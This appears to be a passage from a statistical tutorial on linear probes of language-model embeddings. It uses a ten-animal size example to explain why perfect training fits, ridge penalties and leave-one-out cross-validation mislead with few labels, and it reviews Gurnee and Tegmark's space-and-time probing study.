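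A perfect fit is not evidence against a probe either. Cheng and Barber (2026), in *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?*, study linear models with at least as many dimensions as points. They prove that the best predictor must fit the training data almost exactly when the noise is low enough, and must leave errors close to the noise level when the noise is high enough. The thresholds depend on how the true weights are distributed. A researcher can't tell from training R² alone which case applies.

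### What a ridge penalty changes

Ridge regression chooses the weights w that minimise the sum of squared errors plus λ‖w‖², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because of this penalty, training R² is below 1 even when d is much larger than n, which can make the result look like an ordinary imperfect fit with residual degrees of freedom. The ridge probe in *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) penalises the weights but not the constant, so centring the data removes the constant here too.

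The ten centred embeddings vary along nine perpendicular directions, their principal components. Let sᵢ² be the sum of their squared coordinates along direction i, so that sᵢ is a singular value of the table of centred embeddings. Each direction corresponds to one component of the target vector. Least squares reproduces that component in full, while ridge reproduces only the fraction

fᵢ = sᵢ²/(sᵢ² + λ)

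The effective degrees of freedom are the sum of these fractions, Σ sᵢ²/(sᵢ² + λ). A direction adds almost 1 to the sum if its sᵢ² is far above λ, and almost 0 if it is far below. With λ = 0 every fraction is 1 and the sum is 9. As λ grows, the sum falls towards 0. *Degrees of Freedom* (2023) gives this formula alongside the count for least squares. Bach (2024), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Double Descent for Linear Regression with Random Projections*, notes that the sum is also called the effective dimensionality.

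The penalty lowers the count, but the training fit may be just as uninformative. Suppose the ten embeddings are all equally far apart, as random points in 4,096 dimensions nearly are. All nine sᵢ² are then equal. If the researcher sets λ to that common value, every fraction is one half, and each prediction lies halfway between the average score of 5.5 and the animal's own score. The ant gets 3.25 and the whale 7.75. The errors are half those of the constant guess, so R² is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

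The effective degrees of freedom are now 4.5 instead of 9, and any list of scores would give an R² of exactly 0.75, because the halving applies to any targets. That R² looks like a believable, moderately strong result, but the errors come from the penalty and don't show whether the network represents size. A weak penalty makes even less difference. If each of the 4,096 numbers has variance 1, the sᵢ² are around 4,096, and with λ = 1, the default in scikit-learn, any targets would give a training R² above 0.999999.

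Real embeddings vary more along some directions than others, so the result does depend somewhat on the targets. Ridge leaves a fraction 1 − fᵢ of each component as error, and hence (1 − fᵢ)² of its squared length. Since each component of a random target vector has an average share of 1/(n − 1), the average training R² from chance is

mean R² = Σ fᵢ(2 − fᵢ) / (n − 1)

*A semi-automatic method to guide the choice of ridge parameter* (2012) compares three definitions of degrees of freedom for ridge regression, one of which is the sum in this formula. That sum is never smaller than Σ fᵢ, the usual effective degrees of freedom, so dividing Σ fᵢ by n − 1 understates how much fit chance produces.

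For a worked example, let the nine sᵢ² be 90, 40, 20, 10, 10, 5, 5, 2.5 and 2.5. With λ = 10 the fractions are 0.9, 0.8, 0.67, 0.5, 0.5, 0.33, 0.33, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to 4.43. The sum of fᵢ(2 − fᵢ) is 6.17, and dividing by 9 gives an average R² from chance of 0.69. Other penalties give the following values:

| λ | Effective degrees of freedom | Average training R² from chance |
|---|---|---|
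| 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 7.83 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 4.43 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.24 |

If the researcher obtains a training R² of 0.75 with λ = 10, her result is well within the range of chance, because random Gaussian targets would give 0.69 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.10. The result therefore doesn't support the conclusion that the direction explains three quarters of the variation in size.

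Scores that varied only along the first principal component would reach 0.99 at the same penalty, the highest value any scores could reach. A penalised training fit can therefore carry some information when the embeddings vary unevenly, but the researcher has to compare it with the fit random targets achieve under the same penalty. She can find that fit by shuffling her scores and refitting.

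## What the fitted direction predicts for new points

The ten scores don't determine the size of a hippopotamus, but the minimum-norm solution that the researcher's software returned still predicts a size. The prediction's accuracy depends on how the network's embeddings vary across their 4,096 dimensions, and on whether size lies along directions in which they vary a lot or a little.

### Evenly spread embeddings

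Suppose that size is exactly linear in the embedding, so that y = β·x for some fixed true weights β, and that the scores contain no error. Suppose also that the embeddings are Gaussian with mean 0 and isotropic, meaning that they have the same variance in every direction, here 1. Because the mean is 0, the probe needs no constant.

Substituting y = Xβ into the minimum-norm formula gives

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Xβ = Pβ

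where P projects perpendicularly onto the n-dimensional space that the training embeddings span. The part of β outside that space is the unidentifiable part, which the probe sets to zero. Its error on a new embedding x is (β − Pβ)·x. Since x has variance 1 in every direction, the squared error averages ‖β − Pβ‖², which by Pythagoras equals ‖β‖² − ‖Pβ‖².

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, get the average of ‖Pβ‖² from symmetry. The spanned space is equally likely to have any orientation, so the average is the same if β points along any one of the d coordinate axes. Projecting the d unit vectors along those axes gives squared lengths that always add up to n, so each averages n/d. Hence

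mean squared error = ‖β‖²(1 − n/d)

A constant guess of 0 has a mean squared error of ‖β‖², so on a large set of new points

expected held-out R² = n/d

For n = 10 points in d = 4,096 dimensions, n/d is 0.24 per cent, and the correlation between predicted and true sizes is about √(n/d), or 0.05. An R² of 0.1 would require 410 labelled animals, and an R² of 0.5 would require 2,048.

If the researcher also fits a constant, it comes from the average of only ten animals, which differs by chance from the average of all animals. The expected R² is (n − 1)/d, or 0.22 per cent, compared with guessing that training average, and about −0.10 compared with guessing the average of many new animals. With scores from 1 to 10, the predicted sizes of new animals would scatter around 5.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so the hippopotamus and the shrew would both come out at about 5.5.

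This example assumes that the size direction exists, yet the probe still fails on new animals. With only ten training points, neither a perfect training fit nor a failed held-out test shows whether a direction exists. The researcher would need about 3,200 new animals to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a correlation of 0.05 from zero at the 5 per cent level. If she had that many labels, she would do better to train on most of them.

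### The geometry of a few points

The failure has a geometric explanation. *Geometric representation of high dimension, low sample size data* (Hall, Marron and Neeman, 2005) shows that a few independent standard Gaussian points in a very high-dimensional space form almost the same shape every time. In d dimensions, each point is about √d from the origin, any two points are about √(2d) apart, and the angle between them, seen from the origin, is close to 90 degrees. In 4,096 dimensions, each point is about 64 from the origin, the distances between points are about 90.5, give or take 1, and the angles typically differ from 90 degrees by about one degree.

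A regular simplex is a figure whose corners are all equally far apart, such as an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron. Hall and colleagues drew ten samples of three Gaussian points in 2, 20, 200 and 20,000 dimensions and plotted each sample in the plane through its points. The triangles varied widely in shape in two dimensions, but were fairly close to equilateral in 20 and almost exactly equilateral in 20,000. Nearly all the remaining randomness was in how the triangle was oriented in space.

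Ten isotropic animal embeddings therefore lie near the corners of a simplex with ten corners. The ant is about as far from the mouse as from the whale. Swapping any two corners of a regular simplex leaves the figure unchanged, so every order of sizes, true or not, gives a perfect fit with a weight vector of the same length. If the researcher leaves one animal out, a probe fitted to the other nine predicts their average size for it, whatever its true size. The same geometry is one reason to be cautious about reports that language models arrange related concepts in a simplex.

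Preprocessing can make this approximate figure exact. In *High dimensionality*, Pires and Branco (2019) consider data standardised so that all the directions the points span have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. They prove that any n points in general position with d ≥ n − 1 then form an exact regular simplex, regardless of their original positions. With ten animals, every pair ends up √18, or about 4.24, apart. This follows from a theorem in Abramson and Goldstein's *A Statistical Characterization of Regular Simplices* that p + 1 points in p dimensions form a regular simplex exactly when their covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity. Standardising ensures that it is. A researcher who standardises using only her ten labelled points therefore erases any information in the distances between them.

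Pires and Branco also prove that for any flat arrangement of n points that do not all lie on one line, some projection of such data onto a plane reproduces it, up to scale and position. They demonstrate this with 400 photographs of faces, each with 10,304 pixels, and with 62 tissue samples, each with measurements of 2,000 genes. The researcher could likewise find a plot in which her animals run from small to large along one axis and alphabetically along the other.

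### The same argument as Bayesian evidence

Bayesian statistics makes the point without any held-out animals. The Bayesian evidence for a hypothesis is the probability density it assigns to the observed targets, averaged over the weights that the hypothesis allows. Let the hypothesis be that size is linear in the embedding, with each weight drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance τ², and that each score has Gaussian noise of variance σ². The scores of animals i and j then have covariance τ² xᵢ·xⱼ, and each score has an extra σ² of variance of its own. In matrix form,

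y ~ N(0, K),  K = τ²XXᵀ + σ²I

and the logarithm of the evidence is

log p(y) = −½ yᵀK⁻¹y − ½ log det K − (n/2) log 2π

Only the first term involves the scores. If the embeddings all have the same length and are at right angles to each other, XXᵀ equals cI for some number c, and the first term becomes −‖y‖²/(2(cτ² + σ²)). This depends on the scores only through their sum of squares, which shuffling doesn't change, so all 3,628,800 orders of the ten animals have the same evidence. This remains true if the embeddings also share a mean direction that adds the same amount to every entry of XXᵀ.

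When XXᵀ = cI, the scores also have the same density under the linear hypothesis as under pure noise with variance cτ² + σ². The ratio of the two densities, called the Bayes factor, is therefore 1, and the data do not change the odds between the hypotheses. Isotropic embeddings in 4,096 dimensions only approximately satisfy this condition. If size really is linear and free of noise, the logarithm of the Bayes factor averages about n(n + 1)/(4d), which is 0.007 for ten animals. Individual samples vary around that average with a standard deviation of about 0.12, so ten animals typically shift the odds by only about 10 per cent, in either direction.

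When some embeddings are closer together than others, the evidence can differ between one order of the scores and another. Suppose four animals have embeddings of length 1. The dot product is 0.8 for the ant and the mouse and for the elephant and the whale, and 0 for every other pair. With τ² = 1 and σ² = 0.2, yᵀK⁻¹y is 2 for the real scores, which are −1 for the two small animals and +1 for the two large ones. It is 10 for shuffled scores of −1 for the ant and the elephant and +1 for the mouse and the whale. The real scores therefore have e⁴, or about 55, times the evidence of the shuffled ones.

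Least squares fits both sets of scores perfectly, but the real scores are better evidence for the linear hypothesis. If it is true, animals with similar embeddings should have similar sizes, and only the real scores show that pattern. The evidence is still weak with only four animals, because a third of the ways to assign two −1s and two +1s give both animals in each pair the same score.

*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) proposes the evidence as a score for comparing representations. For each representation, it takes the highest evidence over a family of probes, since different representations did best with different probes.

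### Effective dimension

Real embeddings are not isotropic. In *Optimal Representation Size*, Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026) found that in Pythia, a family of openly released language models, the variances along the principal components fall off roughly as a power law. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) describes another departure from isotropy, the "narrow cone", in which all embeddings point in roughly the same direction, so any two look similar by default.

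The participation ratio is a common measure of how many dimensions the variance really occupies. If v₁, v₂, …, v_d are the variances along the principal components,

participation ratio = (v₁ + … + v_d)² / (v₁² + … + v_d²)

The participation ratio equals d, the number of embedding dimensions, for isotropic embeddings and 1 if all the variance lies along a single direction. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) computes it after subtracting the average embedding, because the direction the embeddings share would otherwise dominate the result. According to *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025), the participation ratio is a "softer" version of the rank and never exceeds it.

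For example, suppose one direction has variance 4,096 and each of the other 4,095 has variance 1. The dominant direction holds half of the total variance, and the participation ratio is about 4, but capturing 95 per cent of the variance still takes about 3,700 components. Reports of effective dimension therefore need to name the measure. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) computes both the participation ratio and the number of components for 95 and 99 per cent of the variance on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences.

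When the participation ratio is low, the points no longer form a nearly regular simplex. With a participation ratio of 4, for example, ten points are generally far from equidistant. Ahn, Marron and colleagues (2007), in *The high-dimension, low-sample-size geometric representation holds under mild conditions*, relaxed Hall and colleagues' assumption that the coordinates are almost independent. For two classes of points with the same mean and covariance, one of the conditions in Nakayama's *Outliers and the Hard-Margin Linear SVM in High-Dimension, Low-Sample-Size Settings* (2026) is that the participation ratio grows without limit as d does.

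Suppose that the dominant direction in the example is size. The squared distance between two animals is then about 8,190 plus the squared difference of their positions along that direction, which averages another 8,192. The ant now really is closer to the mouse than to the whale. The theory of Njaradi and colleagues gives the share of the dominant direction that a minimum-norm fit recovers:

share recovered = v / (v + d/n − 1)

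Here v is the variance along the dominant direction, and the other directions have variance 1. With v = 4,096, d = 4,096 and n = 10, the share is 0.91. The probe predicts about 91 per cent of each new animal's deviation from the average, which gives a held-out R² of roughly 1 − 0.09², or 0.99. The formula holds in the limit of large n and d, so with ten animals the result will vary somewhat around this value.

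This share has the same form as the ridge fraction sᵢ²/(sᵢ² + λ), with d/n − 1 in place of the penalty λ. The 4,095 weak directions act as a penalty even though the researcher has set none. They give each animal its own component, nearly perpendicular to those of the other animals, which the probe can use to correct small errors for that animal without affecting the others much. Bach calls this self-induced regularisation.

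Now suppose the dominant direction separates wild from domestic animals and size lies along one of the weak directions. The participation ratio is still 4 and the training fit still perfect, but the formulas give a held-out R² of n/d, or 0.24 per cent, as in the isotropic case. With only ten animals, the held-out R² can easily be negative, because size and wildness will be somewhat correlated by chance and the probe will rely on that correlation. A low effective dimension therefore helps only if the property lies along the directions with most of the variance.

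### Double descent

Noise in the scores adds a second source of error. For isotropic embeddings, noise of variance σ² and large n and d, Hastie and colleagues show that the mean squared error of the minimum-norm fit approaches

‖β‖²(1 − n/d) + σ² n/(d − n)  if n < d

σ² d/(n − d)  if n > d

The error is measured against the true, noise-free values. The term with ‖β‖² is the bias, which comes from the part of β that the training points don't span. The terms with σ² are the variance, which comes from fitting noise and grows without limit as n approaches d from either side.

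If the signal has five times the variance of the noise, a probe in 4,096 dimensions gives these results:

| Labelled points | Training fit | Held-out R² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | perfect | 0.002 |
| 1,024 | perfect | 0.18 |
| 2,048 | perfect | 0.30 |
| 3,072 | perfect | 0.15 |
| 3,686 | perfect | −0.90 |
| 5,120 | imperfect | 0.20 |
| 8,192 | imperfect | 0.80 |
| 40,960 | imperfect | 0.98 |

Adding a thousand labels to the first 2,048 makes the probe worse because it brings the number of points, n, close to the number of dimensions, d. Near n = d, there is only one exact solution or little variety among them, and fitting the noise exactly takes very large weights, like the weight of 1,000 that fitted three points nearly on a line. This problem eases when n is far below d, because many solutions fit and the shortest has small weights, and when n is far above d, because the noise largely averages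 out. Hastie and colleagues also show that, for isotropic embeddings, a well-chosen ridge penalty beats the minimum-norm fit at every ratio of d to n, and that cross-validation can find that penalty.

Researchers more often keep the data fixed and increase the number of parameters. As a model grows, its error on new data falls, rises towards the point where it can just fit the training set, and then falls again. This pattern is called double descent. Bach reproduces it for linear regression with 200 points in 400 dimensions, by fitting to m random projections of the data. The variance becomes very large at m = 200 and then declines. He chose embeddings with unequal variances because isotropic ones don't produce the initial fall and rise. For a probe with a constant, fitted to the ten animals, the error on new data would be highest at around nine weights, where the probe first fits the training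 data perfectly.

The second descent doesn't always lead to good predictions. If the researcher keeps n fixed and adds isotropic dimensions, the variance vanishes but the bias grows, and the error approaches that of the constant guess. If the noise is at least as large as the signal, the minimum-norm fit is worse than the constant guess for every d above n. Frei, Muthukumar and Yang (2023) explain in *Reconsidering Overfitting in the Age of Overparameterized Models* that good performance requires the variance to decay as dimensions are added while the bias stays low.

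Hastie and colleagues give an example in which this happens. A few hidden variables determine the property, and each number in the embedding is a noisy measurement of them, so each added number provides more information about the same variables. For natural choices of the model's settings, the error keeps falling as d grows beyond n, and at large d the minimum-norm fit does as well as ridge regression with the best penalty. If size were one of a few such variables in a language model, a long embedding would help the researcher.

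### Benign overfitting

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, ask when a minimum-norm fit can match noisy targets exactly and still predict almost as well as the true weights. They call such overfitting benign. Their answer uses two measures of effective dimension. With the variances in descending order, and the k largest removed, these are

r_k = (v_{k+1} + v_{k+2} + …) / v_{k+1}

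R_k = (v_{k+1} + v_{k+2} + …)² / (v_{k+1}² + v_{k+2}² + …)

With k = 0, R_k is the participation ratio. Let k be the smallest number of leading directions whose removal makes r_k at least a certain constant times n. Overfitting is benign if three ratios all approach zero as n grows:

- r₀/n, which keeps the total variance small enough, relative to the largest variance, for n points to recover the signal;
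- k/n, which requires few leading directions compared with the number of points;
- n/R_k, which requires many weak directions of similar variance, so that the fitted noise spreads thinly over them.

The isotropic and dominant-direction examples differ greatly only in r₀/n. For ten isotropic points in 4,096 dimensions, k is 0 and n/R_k is 0.002, so fitting the noise does almost no harm, but r₀/n is 410, so the fit loses the signal. With one dominant direction of variance 4,096, r₀/n is 0.2, k/n is 0.1 and n/R_k is 0.002. These values are only a rough guide because the theorem leaves its constants unspecified, but they agree with the held-out R² of 0.99 when size lies along the dominant direction.

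The conditions are stricter in some settings than in others. For a fixed distribution in infinitely many dimensions, Bartlett and colleagues find that power-law variances must fall off almost exactly as 1/k, just fast enough for their sum to be finite. In a finite space with many more dimensions than points, the leading variances can fall very quickly, provided that every direction also has the same small amount of extra variance. Summed over all directions, this extra variance must be small compared with n, but not exponentially small.

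The proofs also assume that the coordinates along the principal components are independent. Bartlett and colleagues note that this assumption fails for a standard linear approximation of neural networks, and a language model's embeddings may not satisfy it either. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) studies exact fits that minimise other measures of the weights' size, such as the sum of their absolute values, and shows that whether overfitting is benign can depend strongly on whether the data are Gaussian.

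Cheng and Barber's noise thresholds also reflect a kind of effective dimension, that of the distribution from which the true weights are drawn. If that distribution is concentrated near a low-dimensional subspace, a near-perfect fit is usually harmful and is necessary only when the noise is extremely low.

### A theory of probes on pretrained networks

Njaradi and colleagues model both training a network and then probing it. In their model, pretraining finds the m leading principal components of a large unlabelled dataset, and the probe is a least-squares fit to those components on a separate labelled dataset of n points. They derive the errors exactly for large datasets. The training error is zero once m exceeds n, because the probe then has more parameters than points to fit.

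The error on new points depends on the amounts of labelled and unlabelled data, the noise, the strength of the dominant direction, and how closely the property aligns with it. Some of the error comes from signal in the retained components that the labelled points don't determine. Some comes from signal in the discarded components, which the probe can wrongly attribute to the retained ones. Keeping very few components works best when unlabelled data is plentiful, labels are few and the property is well aligned with the dominant direction. With many labels, it is best to keep nearly all components.

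Their experiments on Pythia models partly support this. They trained probes to classify the sentiment of sentences, keeping different numbers of components. With 2,000 labelled sentences, keeping fewer components helped the models with longer pretraining. With larger labelled datasets, accuracy rose steadily as they kept more. With only about 100 labelled sentences, the best number of components was high again. They link this to weak alignment between sentiment and the dominant directions. Tests on nine other language datasets and on models with 70 million and 410 million parameters gave broadly similar results.

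This last finding matters for the researcher because her sample of ten animals is closer in size to 100 sentences than to 2,000. She can't assume that the property she cares about lies along the directions in which a model's embeddings vary most. She can estimate the variances without labels by running thousands of words through the model. Her ten labelled embeddings are too few for this, since after centring their participation ratio can't exceed 9. But she can't tell from the variances or the training R² where size lies among the directions. To find out whether her perfect fit generalises, she needs the true sizes of animals that she did not use in the fit.

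## Testing on held-out data

The researcher can test her perfect fit directly by keeping some labelled animals out of it. She fits the probe to the remaining animals, predicts the sizes of those she kept back, and compares the predictions with the true sizes. The probe wasn't fitted to those sizes, so it can't match them automatically. This test settles most doubts about memorisation when there are thousands of labels, but with only ten, every way of dividing the data has problems.

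### Dividing ten animals

Many studies use a single random split, with 80 per cent of the points for training and 20 per cent for testing. That would leave the researcher only two test animals. Suppose that her network holds no information about size, and that her probe always predicts the average size of its eight training animals. If the test animals are the lion and the horse, whose sizes are 6 and 7, the probe predicts 5.25 for both. Its R², which compares its errors with those from guessing the average size of the two test animals, is −6.25. If the test animals are the ant and the whale, the probe predicts 5.5 for both and its R² is 0. The same useless probe gets very different scores because guessing the test animals' average is almost right when they are similar in size.

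Testing whether the fit ranks held-out animals correctly is no more reliable. A random direction has a 1 in 2 chance of ranking two test animals correctly. With five test animals, the chance falls to 1 in 120, but only five animals remain for training.

K-fold cross-validation uses every label for both training and testing. With five folds, the researcher

1. divides the ten animals at random into five groups of two, called folds;
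2. fits a probe to the eight animals outside one fold and predicts the two inside it;
3. repeats this for every fold, so that each animal gets a prediction from a probe that did not use its score;
4. computes one R² from all ten predictions.

Computing R² within each fold and averaging the results would again rely on unstable scores from two animals each. Even the pooled score measures how well the fitting method works with eight animals and does not directly test the direction fitted to all ten.

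Leave-one-out cross-validation uses ten folds of one animal each. It appeals to researchers with few labels because each probe trains on the other nine animals and the result doesn't depend on a random division. But the method is most biased when labels are few.

### Leave-one-out on a regular simplex

Isotropic embeddings in thousands of dimensions lie near the corners of a regular simplex, where all points are equally far apart. On an exact simplex, a leave-one-out probe always predicts the average score of the other animals. To prove this, leave out animal j. Let m be the average embedding of the other n − 1 animals and ȳ₋ⱼ their average score. The minimum-norm probe predicts

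ŷⱼ = ȳ₋ⱼ + w·(xⱼ − m)

where w is a weighted sum of the centred training embeddings, and therefore also a weighted sum of differences xᵢ − xₖ between training animals. Take any two of these animals, i and k. The omitted point xⱼ is equally far from both, because all distances are equal, and so is m, by symmetry. All the points equally far from xᵢ and xₖ form a hyperplane perpendicular to xᵢ − xₖ. Since xⱼ and m both lie in it, xⱼ − m is perpendicular to xᵢ − xₖ. This holds for every pair of training animals, so xⱼ − m is perpendicular to w as well, and the last term of the prediction is zero.

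A ridge penalty makes no difference, since ridge weights are also a weighted sum of the centred training embeddings. If ȳ is the average of all n scores, the prediction is

ŷⱼ = (nȳ − yⱼ)/(n − 1) = ȳ − (yⱼ − ȳ)/(n − 1)

The larger the omitted animal, the smaller its predicted size. The relation is exactly linear, so the predictions have a correlation of −1 with the truth. Each error, yⱼ − ŷⱼ, is n/(n − 1) times the animal's deviation from the average, which gives

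R² = 1 − (n/(n − 1))²

For ten animals, the held-out R² is −0.23, although each of the ten probes has a training R² of 1. The predicted size is 6 for the ant and 5 for the whale. The formula gives a held-out R² of −0.07 for 30 points and −0.02 for 100.

The correlation of −1 comes entirely from the way the researcher divided the data, and the proof holds whether or not the network represents size. R² is exactly 0 under the other convention, which compares each prediction with the average of the training points, because the probe predicts that average.

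For isotropic Gaussian embeddings in 4,096 dimensions, the simplex is only approximate, and the correlation is typically about −0.9. The theorem of Abramson and Goldstein implies that the researcher can accidentally make the simplex exact by first standardising her ten embeddings together. The leave-one-out R² will then be −0.23 for any network and any scores.

The bias also affects embeddings that do not form a simplex. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, trace it to the training average, which shifts away from each removed point. They built a classifier that ignored the inputs and returned the negative of its average training label. It scored a perfect AUROC of 1 on random labels under leave-one-out.

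Ordinary classifiers err in the opposite direction because they tend to predict values near the training average. On random data, where a fair test gives an AUROC of 0.5, logistic regression with a ridge penalty averaged 0.23. Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which depend less on the training average, both averaged 0.48. A stronger penalty pulls predictions closer to the training average, so researchers who use leave-one-out to choose the penalty can also end up with one that is too weak.

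The remedy is to keep the training average the same in every fold. For yes-or-no labels, Austin and colleagues removed one random training point of the opposite class each time they held one out. On 49 public datasets, this raised the median AUROC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. The animal researcher could leave out pairs whose sizes add to 11, such as the ant with the whale and the mouse with the elephant. Her training average would then always be 5.5, and on a simplex her R² would be 0.

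### Error bars on small samples

Scores from small samples are also noisy. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, simulated two classes of points that a linear classifier could tell apart with 75 per cent accuracy. He estimated the accuracy by cross-validation and compared it with the accuracy on 10,000 new points. From these simulations and from studies of brain scans, he gives the following rough 90 per cent bounds for yes-or-no classification:

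| Labelled points | Error of the cross-validated accuracy |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±15 percentage points |
| 100 | ±10 percentage points |
| 300 | ±6 percentage points |
| 1,000 | ±3 percentage points |

An accuracy of 60 per cent on 100 balanced labels is hard to distinguish from guessing. Much of the error comes from counting successes in a small sample. For a classifier that is right 75 per cent of the time, 100 independent test points give an error of about ±7 percentage points. The rest arises because the classifier changes with the training sample. Correlated data can make the error larger.

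Researchers often compute error bars from the spread of scores across folds, but these are too narrow. In five-fold cross-validation of ten animals, any two training sets share six of their eight animals, so the fold scores are not independent. In Varoquaux's simulations, the usual formulas gave error bars that were, at best, about 0.7 times as wide as they should have been. *Validating the Validation* (2019) adapts his simulation to AUROC and also finds that the error bars are often too narrow.

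### Choosing the layer and the penalty

Besides fitting the probe's weights, the researcher usually has to pick a layer, a regularization penalty, and perhaps a prompt or a way of averaging tokens. If she tries many combinations and reports the one with the best held-out score, she has used the test labels to choose among them, and the score is no longer a fair estimate of performance on new data.

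Suppose a researcher has 20 held-out yes-or-no labels and a model with 32 layers, none of which carries any information about the labels. A probe on one layer would get at least 15 of the 20 right about 2 per cent of the time. If she probed every layer and the results were independent, at least one of the 32 probes would do this well about 49 per cent of the time. Neighbouring layers have similar embeddings, so the real figure would be lower, but trying several penalties and prompts would raise it again.

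Varoquaux showed the effect on real data. He took brain scans of a person looking at faces and places, and swapped the two labels in every other session, so that the expected accuracy of any method was 50 per cent. He then tried almost 50 standard combinations of classifier, feature selection and smoothing. With all 12 sessions, their cross-validated accuracies ranged from 44 to 52 per cent. With only 4 sessions, the best reached 71 per cent.

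Nested cross-validation avoids this by making every choice inside the training data. For each outer fold, the researcher

1. sets the fold aside;
2. runs a second cross-validation on the remaining points for every combination of layer and penalty;
3. refits the best combination to all of the remaining points;
4. predicts the fold she set aside.

The chosen layer may differ between outer folds. The final score then correctly reflects any performance lost by having to choose a layer. Any preprocessing that depends on the data, such as centring or finding principal components, should also be fitted using only the training folds.

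With ten animals, nested cross-validation is possible but not very useful. The inner probes would train on eight animals or fewer, and if the embeddings formed a regular simplex, all layers and penalties would get the same score. The researcher would do better to fix the layer and the penalty before she looks at the labels.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to tell right answers from wrong ones in medical exam questions. They rewrote the questions in several styles, and for each style reported the layer with the highest AUROC on the test set itself. A median of eight layers scored within the margin of error of the best one, so the exact choice of layer matters little, but the highest of several noisy scores is still likely to be too high.

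### Related examples on both sides of the split

A random split is a fair test only if the test points are independent of the training points. If a researcher trains a probe on "elephant" and tests it on "African elephant", the probe may score well because the two embeddings are almost the same. This leakage usually makes a probe look better than it is, but in a balanced dataset it can push accuracy below chance.

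This happened in a 2024 experiment on whether Llama-2-13B represents the XOR of pairs of yes-or-no features, which is true when exactly one of the two features is true. The data were roughly 3,000 statements about the locations of cities, half of them negations of the other half. A random 80 per cent of each half went into training. Each embedding had 5,120 numbers, more than twice the number of training statements, so a perfect training fit was not evidence that the model represents XOR.

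As a control, the experimenter repeated the analysis on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Some probes then scored below 50 per cent on held-out statements. This seems odd at first, because a probe that has learned nothing should be right about half the time.

The likely explanation is that the dataset was balanced before the split. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false, and the embeddings encode that a statement is about India but not whether it is true. The experimenter holds out two. If both are true, the training set has three true and five false statements about India, so the probe learns to label statements about India false and gets both test statements wrong. The same happens, with the labels reversed, if both are false. If one is true and one is false, the probe gets one right. This last case has a probability of 5/9, so the expected accuracy is 5/18,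 or 28 per cent.

Leave-one-out has the same problem, because holding out an example makes its label less common in the training set. The extreme case is a statement and its negation split between the training and test sets. If their embeddings are nearly identical, the probe gives the test statement its partner's label, which is always wrong. The scores far below chance did not recur when the experimenter switched to 10,000 inputs with randomly generated text and randomly chosen words.

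The solution is to split the data by group rather than by statement. Mishra and colleagues sampled 500 exam questions, paired each with one right and one wrong answer, and kept each pair on the same side of the split. A probe that responds only to the question then gives both versions the same label and is right half the time. They also kept each pair together when resampling to calculate confidence intervals, because treating the two versions as independent would have made the intervals too narrow.

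### Probes for space and time

Gurnee and Tegmark set an early example of good practice in their 2023 study of places and dates. They built six datasets of between 19,838 and 39,585 entries each: places in the world; places in the United States; places in New York City; historical figures with their years of death; songs, films and books with their release dates; and news headlines with their publication dates. They fitted ridge probes at each layer of Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and of smaller Pythia models.

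As a precaution, they put all the buildings of one complex, such as a university or an airport, on the same side of the train-test split, and did the same with all the works of one artist or author. They chose the ridge penalty by leave-one-out cross-validation within the training set. With so many names, removing one hardly changes the training average, so the bias that ruins this method for ten animals is negligible.

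Held-out R² rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. It was higher for larger models: for places around the world, it was 0.881 with the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.911 with the 70-billion-parameter one. Small neural-network probes reached 0.926 on the larger model, so allowing a non-linear fit added little. Putting ten random tokens before a place's name lowered the score, but asking for its latitude and longitude made almost no difference.

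With a random split, cities from the same countries appear in both the training and test sets. The probe could therefore have scored well on held-out cities by using only country labels to place every city near its country's centre.

Gurnee and Tegmark therefore withheld whole countries from the probe's training data. If the model had only country directions, all nearly perpendicular, the countries would lie near the corners of a simplex. A probe trained without France would then place every French city near the average location of the training places, just as a leave-one-out probe predicts that the hippopotamus is the average size of the other animals. They ran the same test with American states, New York boroughs, centuries, decades and years.

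They scored it by proximity error, the share of names whose predicted positions are closer to the true place than the prediction for the place itself. A perfect prediction has an error of 0, and random predictions average 0.5. This measure allows for local differences in scale, since an error of 500 kilometres matters more on the American East Coast than in Siberia. The results for the largest model were:

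| Dataset | Names | Held-out R² | Proximity error, ordinary split | Proximity error, block withheld | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 | country |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 | state |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 | borough |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 | century |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 | decade |
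| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 | year |

The error for places in withheld countries more than doubled but stayed far below chance. Maps of the predictions showed withheld countries in roughly the right direction but at the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents location and that the probe memorises how to convert the model's coordinates into latitude and longitude. They add that yes-or-no features for regions that cross national borders could also produce this result. The evidence is stronger for dates, where withholding a block made little difference, and weakest for New York, where the error was close to chance.

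They also withheld whole types of place or work, to check whether the model had one latitude direction for cities and another for natural landmarks. For world places, the proximity error rose only from 0.113 to 0.147. For songs, films and books, it rose from 0.159 to 0.271, but the predicted dates stayed largely in the correct order.

They also trained probes on only the leading principal components of the embeddings to limit memorisation, which cut the number of weights by a factor of 100 to 1,000. As they added components, the rank correlation between predicted and true values rose much faster than R². So the leading components seem to contain the order of places and dates, while the probe needs more weights to turn that order into degrees and years.

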